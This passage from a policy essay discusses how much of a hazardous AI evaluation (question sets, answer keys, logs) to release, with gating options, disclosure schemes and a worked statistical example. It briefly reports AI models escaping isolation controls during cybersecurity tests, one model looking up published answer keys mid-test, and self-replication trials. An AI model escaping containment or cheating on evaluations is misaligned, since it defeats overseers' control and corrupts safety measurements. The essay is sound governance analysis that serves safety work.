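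Language causes a similar problem. Foreign readers can most easily find the Chinese evaluations published in English on arXiv, but there is no reason to think these are typical. Researchers whose performance assessments require papers in Chinese journals have to send some work there, and at least some of those journals require a stamped secrecy certificate that arXiv doesn't ask for. China also has its own preprint server, the National Preprint Platform (国家预印本平台), whose slogan is "first released in China, known around the world". In November 2026, the popular papers on its front page included at least one in Chinese. An auditor has to search the server in Chinese to find out whether it holds any hazard evaluations.

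Internal reports are harder still to find. A ministry's institute may test models for its own officials and never write a paper, and so may the American and British governments. Press attention narrows the sample further, because a paper announcing that models have crossed a "red line" gets much more coverage than one that found nothing alarming. Open Chinese papers are therefore good evidence of what some Chinese researchers choose to release, but poor evidence of how much Chinese hazard testing is published.

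### Scientific norm, strategy or weak review

One possible explanation for an open repository is normal scientific practice, since others can't check a benchmark they can't run. The behaviour of American universities supports this, as the SOSBench team released its harmful requests openly and Chinese policy can't explain that. The norm doesn't fully account for Shanghai AI Laboratory's decision to cut parts of its cyberattack agent's instructions, but scientists everywhere make exceptions for hazardous details.

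Others see openness as a strategy, which explains why officials tolerate and sometimes reward it better than why a research group in Shanghai uploads its code. In this view, open benchmarks win users abroad, give Chinese experts standing in safety talks and help Chinese tests become international standards. The State Council did ask for internationally influential open-source projects, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's director helps to write national standards. But a coordinated strategy ought to include the companies, whose models are the ones used around the world, and most of them published nothing about safety until very recently. Nor can the strategy explain releases that came before the policy.

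Some evidence suggests that Chinese groups release more because nobody checks their files for hazards. The PACEbench paper has no ethics statement, and secrecy checks aren't designed to catch hazardous content. But the warning on SOSBench doesn't cover misuse either, and Fudan's researchers took precautions with their self-replication trials. Weak hazard review seems to be a problem in academic AI research generally, and the Chinese examples don't show that it is worse in China.

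The scientific norm of open publication, backed by ordinary career incentives, explains the most with the fewest assumptions. But almost all the evidence for this explanation comes from material of low or moderate hazard, which a careful reviewer might have approved for release anyway. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese group deciding how to handle an answer key as sensitive as SecureBio's.

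## Deciding how much of a new evaluation to release

A Chinese university group that wrote an answer key as sensitive as SecureBio's would find plenty of advice on releasing AI models but very little on releasing tests of them. It would have to decide separately about releasing each layer of its test, and answering five questions in order settles most cases.

### Five questions in order

The group should start with how much the material adds to what people can already get, which risk researchers call *marginal risk*. In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues apply this idea to models. They argue that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only repeats cheap, widely available capabilities, but admit that most evaluations don't compare models with what is already available.

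For a question set, the comparison takes a few days. Someone with a relevant degree picks 30 answers at random, spends up to an hour looking for each one and counts how many they find. If they find all 30, probably fewer than 10% of the answers in the whole set are hard to find. In a set of 500, that could still be almost 50 questions, so a specialist also has to read the full answer key. Small releases also add up. If ten groups each release 40 borderline questions, each could truthfully say that it added little, but together they have released 400.

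If the material does add something, the group has to ask who could misuse it. Tse and colleagues sort the possible misusers of a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. For the largest open-weight models, they expect the risk to be concentrated among the best-resourced, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of hardware and skill. An answer key has no such barrier, because anyone with a phone can open it. A state weapons programme would gain little from the key because it has its own virologists. The key would probably be most useful to people who have some laboratory training but nobody to ask when an experiment fails.

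The next question is who needs the material to check the result. Most readers need the scores, the method and a few sample questions. Only people looking for mistakes in the answer key need the key itself. For a specialised virology test, there may be a few dozen such people in the world, in which case a few dozen copies would be enough.

Whether release would spoil the test depends on how long the group wants to use it. Contamination matters a lot if the group wants to follow models for three years, but not if it runs the test only once. A published answer key can also spoil a test without entering training data, because an agent with web access can look it up during the test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro showed some tendency to do when Concordia AI assessed it.

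The last question is whether the group can undo the release. It almost never can, but it can release withheld files later. If the answers to the earlier questions are unclear, the group should therefore start with the narrower release and set a date to reconsider. Without a date, temporary withholding tends to become permanent when the student who looks after the files graduates.

### What each option protects and costs

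| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everyone's ability to check and rerun the test | Contamination, and no control over hazardous parts | Models do much better on the published questions than on new ones like them |
| Filtered | The most hazardous items | Outsiders can't check what the owner removed | Someone works out a removed item from the ones around it |
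| Gated | The files, from casual downloads and automated copying | Staff time, and slow or unfair access | Questions appear on a public site, or requests go unanswered for months |
| Results only | All the questions, code and logs | Outsiders can't find mistakes in them | Another group's test gives a very different result |
| Private test for others | The questions, while other people's models still get scores | Work for the owner, and trust from everyone else | A second evaluator with access to the questions gets a different score |

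The last column leaves out misuse because someone who used a published answer key to grow a virus would not cite the key, so the owner would seldom hear of it.

Gated files are only as secure as the system that stores them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. A group with a dangerous answer key should keep it off shared platforms and send encrypted copies to the few people it has approved.

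A private test can also leak through the model it measures. The test's owner must either run an open-weight model on its own machines or trust the model's developer not to keep the questions or train on them. Testing a model on an undisclosed software flaw involves the same choice.

### What the existing guidance covers

The best-known Chinese guidance is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI updated to version 2.0 in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2025 version as an example for developers to adopt, so *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy institute GCSP, goes too far in describing the laboratory as requiring tests for extreme risks before release. One of that version's red lines for biology was a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful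 agents, and the tests it prescribed included WMDP and LAB-Bench. Both are public, so a developer without private questions can use them, but WMDP had already become too easy to separate leading models.

According to Tse and colleagues, many of the measures in version 2.0 assume that the developer keeps control of the model. For a model in the yellow zone, the developer checks who the users are, restricts what they can ask and what the model can answer, and oversees where the model runs. The framework also covers the developer's risk committees and review boards. A university could set up a similar review board to check files for hazards before uploading them, which its secrecy office doesn't do.

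Tse and colleagues wrote their companion framework for models whose weights become public, where most of those controls disappear. The framework allows full release of a green model and suspends release of a red one. For a yellow model, they suggest a staged release or access for vetted researchers. Their example is GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to more users through an interface, and later to everyone as weights. Z.AI makes GLM-5.3 and co-wrote the framework, so it has a stake in the example.

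In their section on transparency and social oversight, Tse and colleagues treat openness as a form of governance, because outsiders can find flaws that the developer missed. They add that this works only if the outsiders have the skills to act on what they find and can coordinate. They want developers to disclose whether a model uses extended reasoning, whether safety monitors read all of that reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains. These disclosures belong to the method layer and would help an attacker very little. They also suggest giving auditors full access before release, then widening access in steps.

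Their advice on documents is riskier to follow literally. They recommend publishing "evaluation data" alongside the weights and list a release that included benchmarks as an example of best practice, but they don't distinguish scores from answer keys there. A developer that had written its own virology test could take this as a reason to publish the answer key, which would be the most hazardous file it owned.

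American companies have written more about what to report from a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three common approaches:

- *Relative* assessments compare a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe, often on public benchmarks.
- *Bottleneck* assessments test for a skill that an attacker would need and probably lacks.
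- *Threat simulations* have people attempt a large part of a realistic attack, with and without the model.

For bottleneck assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says that reports may include error margins and explain how the developer chose its threshold, why a score does or doesn't mean that the bottleneck is gone, and what the testers could have missed. Its good practices for comparing models include checking the training data for test questions and distinguishing a refusal from a lack of ability. A developer can publish all of this without releasing any questions. The Forum's chapters on these two approaches give no rule for who should get the questions.

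Advice about releasing model weights applies only partly to test files. Both kinds of release are irreversible, and marginal risk is a sensible starting point for both. But much of the technical work on open weights concerns safeguards that survive retraining, and a text file has no safeguards to remove. Unlike weights, which stay useful however many people download them, a test loses value as its answers spread. Defenders can also run open weights on their own computers to look for software flaws, but a hospital would gain much less from an answer key about growing dangerous viruses.

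Test owners have a big advantage over model developers in that they can decide question by question what to release. Tse and colleagues report that putting selected skills into separate parts of a model, so that a developer can withhold them at release, has worked only at small scale.

Their framework also leaves out loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase that risk. It therefore offers little help to a group deciding how much of its self-replication logs to release.

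### Telling defenders first

Some results are hazardous mainly because they show that an attack is now possible. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the software practice of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Under the proposal, anyone who finds a dangerous capability in a model reports it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

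They work through two invented cases: a developer finds a cyberattack capability before release, and an open-source biology tool becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. The comparison with software fits the cyberattack case well, because defenders can use the same capability to find and fix flaws in important systems. It fits the biology case badly because a software maker can often issue a fix within weeks, after which publication is fairly safe, but a vaccine or a better detection system can take years. A group that waited for one might never publish, so it would need to agree with the coordinator on a date for publishing the general finding and probably withhold the details permanently.

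Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much because they fear liability, or too little because they are unsure the law protects them. The proposal also built on a presidential order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. According to GCSP, Trump signed a different order in June 2026, for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The scheme centres on cybersecurity and covers developers' models, so it gives an academic group no guidance on handling a hazardous log.

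A Chinese group that reported an undisclosed software flaw to an American coordinator would risk breaching China's vulnerability rules. The two countries don't seem to have a public channel for reporting dangerous capabilities that involve no software flaw to each other.

### What researchers have measured

Some evidence suggests that openness helps replication, since two groups could compare their SOSBench results only because the test set was public. But readers could find the mistakes in the Shanghai AI Laboratory and PACEbench papers without seeing any hazardous material. Publishing the results and method in full therefore gives a group much of the benefit of openness at almost no risk.

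The argument that releasing an evaluation helps poorer research groups is reasonable but has less evidence behind it. Tse and colleagues argue that open models let researchers with fewer resources build on existing work, and the same should hold for tests. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which relies heavily on public question sets, is a good example. But nobody seems to have counted the groups that gave up on an evaluation because they couldn't get access to a gated question set.

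The argument for gating evaluations to prevent misuse rests on specialists' judgement. No published study seems to have measured whether people do better at a hazardous task with an evaluation's answer key than without it. Researchers could test this safely by giving half of a group of biology students the answer key to a question set about a harmless organism, then comparing how often each half's experiments fail. Until somebody does, some caution is justified because a release can't be undone, but that isn't a good reason to gate everything.

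Researchers have measured contamination, mostly outside hazard testing. The direct method is to search a model's training data for the questions. Outsiders usually can't do this because even open-weight developers seldom publish that data, so they compare scores on old and new questions. In 2024, the American data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

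If contamination had a similar effect on WMDP, it could explain only a small part of o4-mini's 27-point lead over the experts in biology. Arithmetic may be a poor guide, though, because a model can work out a sum it has never seen but must have read a fact to know it. CAISI couldn't separate contamination from other explanations in its tests of DeepSeek V4. Concordia AI checked for contamination in its assessment of V4 Pro, but its published summary gives no figures. Owners of hazardous question sets are therefore guarding against contamination even though nobody has published how much it affects scores on those sets.

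### When gating shuts out Chinese evaluators

If Western groups restrict access to their best tests, Chinese evaluators may have to use weaker ones, which could also harm people outside China. A laboratory that can't measure a model's virology skills may advise a developer to release weights that the developer should have withheld, and anyone can then download them. This objection to restricting access holds even if no test owner has ever turned down a Chinese applicant, because groups that expect a refusal don't apply.

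Owners of the most sensitive evaluation sets could address this by publishing their conditions for access and counting their refusals by reason, which would carry less risk than opening the sets to everyone. A condition such as "the institution has a biosafety committee and names one person responsible for the file" would apply equally to Fudan and Stanford. American sanctions or Chinese data rules could still block some transfers.

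Shared private testing, of the kind SecureBio could offer a Chinese laboratory, avoids giving the questions to the other side. If the two sides don't trust each other to run the test, a host that both trust could do it. Singapore is an obvious candidate because many of the people who would have to agree already work together there. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, two Tsinghua professors, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Yoshua Bengio and several American academics. They take part as individuals, and the document is about research priorities, so it doesn't commit anyone to exchanging tests.

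Evaluators can already test foreign models more easily than they can share questions abroad. Concordia AI, for example, included OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in its comparison for DeepSeek. The European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. If discussions like this produce a common standard, owners of gated question sets could use it to decide whom to approve.

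Two groups could even check their tests against each other without sharing any questions. For example, a Chinese and an American group could each write a private virology test, run it on the same six open-weight models on their own computers, and publish how the models ranked. Two unrelated rankings of six models have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly, so a match would be good evidence that the tests measure something in common. That might just be general ability, so the groups should pick models that score about the same on public science tests.

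### An invented set of 500 questions

Suppose a Chinese university group writes 500 questions about failed laboratory experiments. Outside specialists judge 40 of the questions hazardous because the answers contain practical knowledge about dangerous organisms that is hard to find in print. The other 460 cover everyday work. This example and all its scores are invented.

The group shuffles the 460 harmless questions and publishes 360 with their answers. It shares the remaining 100 only with approved researchers, who can use them to check for contamination. It withholds the 40 hazardous questions, asks two outside virologists to check the answer key under a confidentiality agreement, and offers to test other people's open-weight models on the questions. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of the unpublished files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them, so it can later prove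 it didn't alter the questions to suit a result.

Splitting the set makes each score less certain. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This treats the questions as a random sample of all the similar ones the group could have written. For a model that gets 60% right in every part, the formula gives:

| Part | Questions | Margin of error | Plausible range |
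|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 500 | ±4.3 points | 56–64% |
| Open | 360 | ±5.1 points | 55–65% |
| Gated | 100 | ±9.6 points | 50–70% |
| Withheld | 40 | ±15.2 points | 45–75% |

People who have only the 360 open questions lose very little precision. The score on the 40 hazardous questions is much less precise. If experts get 50% of those right and the model gets 60%, we can't conclude that the model is better. To reduce the margin to five points, the group would need about 370 hazardous questions, which is more than nine times as much dangerous material to write and guard. Running the same 40 questions repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but it doesn't make up for having so few questions.

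The contamination check is also weaker than it looks. If a later model scores 70% on the open questions and 60% on the gated ones, the margin of error for the difference is 10.7 points, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance. An even split of 230 open and 230 gated questions would reduce the margin to 8.7 points, and the same gap would exceed it, but the public would have 130 fewer questions.

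The group should report the score on the hazardous questions separately, because a total would obscure it. Suppose two models both get 276 of the 460 harmless questions right, but one answers 12 of the 40 hazardous questions correctly and the other answers 36. Their totals would be 57.6% and 62.4%, less than five points apart, even though they scored 30% and 90% on the hazardous questions.

After two years, the group could publish the 100 gated questions and write new ones to replace them. It should keep the 40 withheld questions secret even if it retires the test, because their answers would still be just as useful to an attacker.
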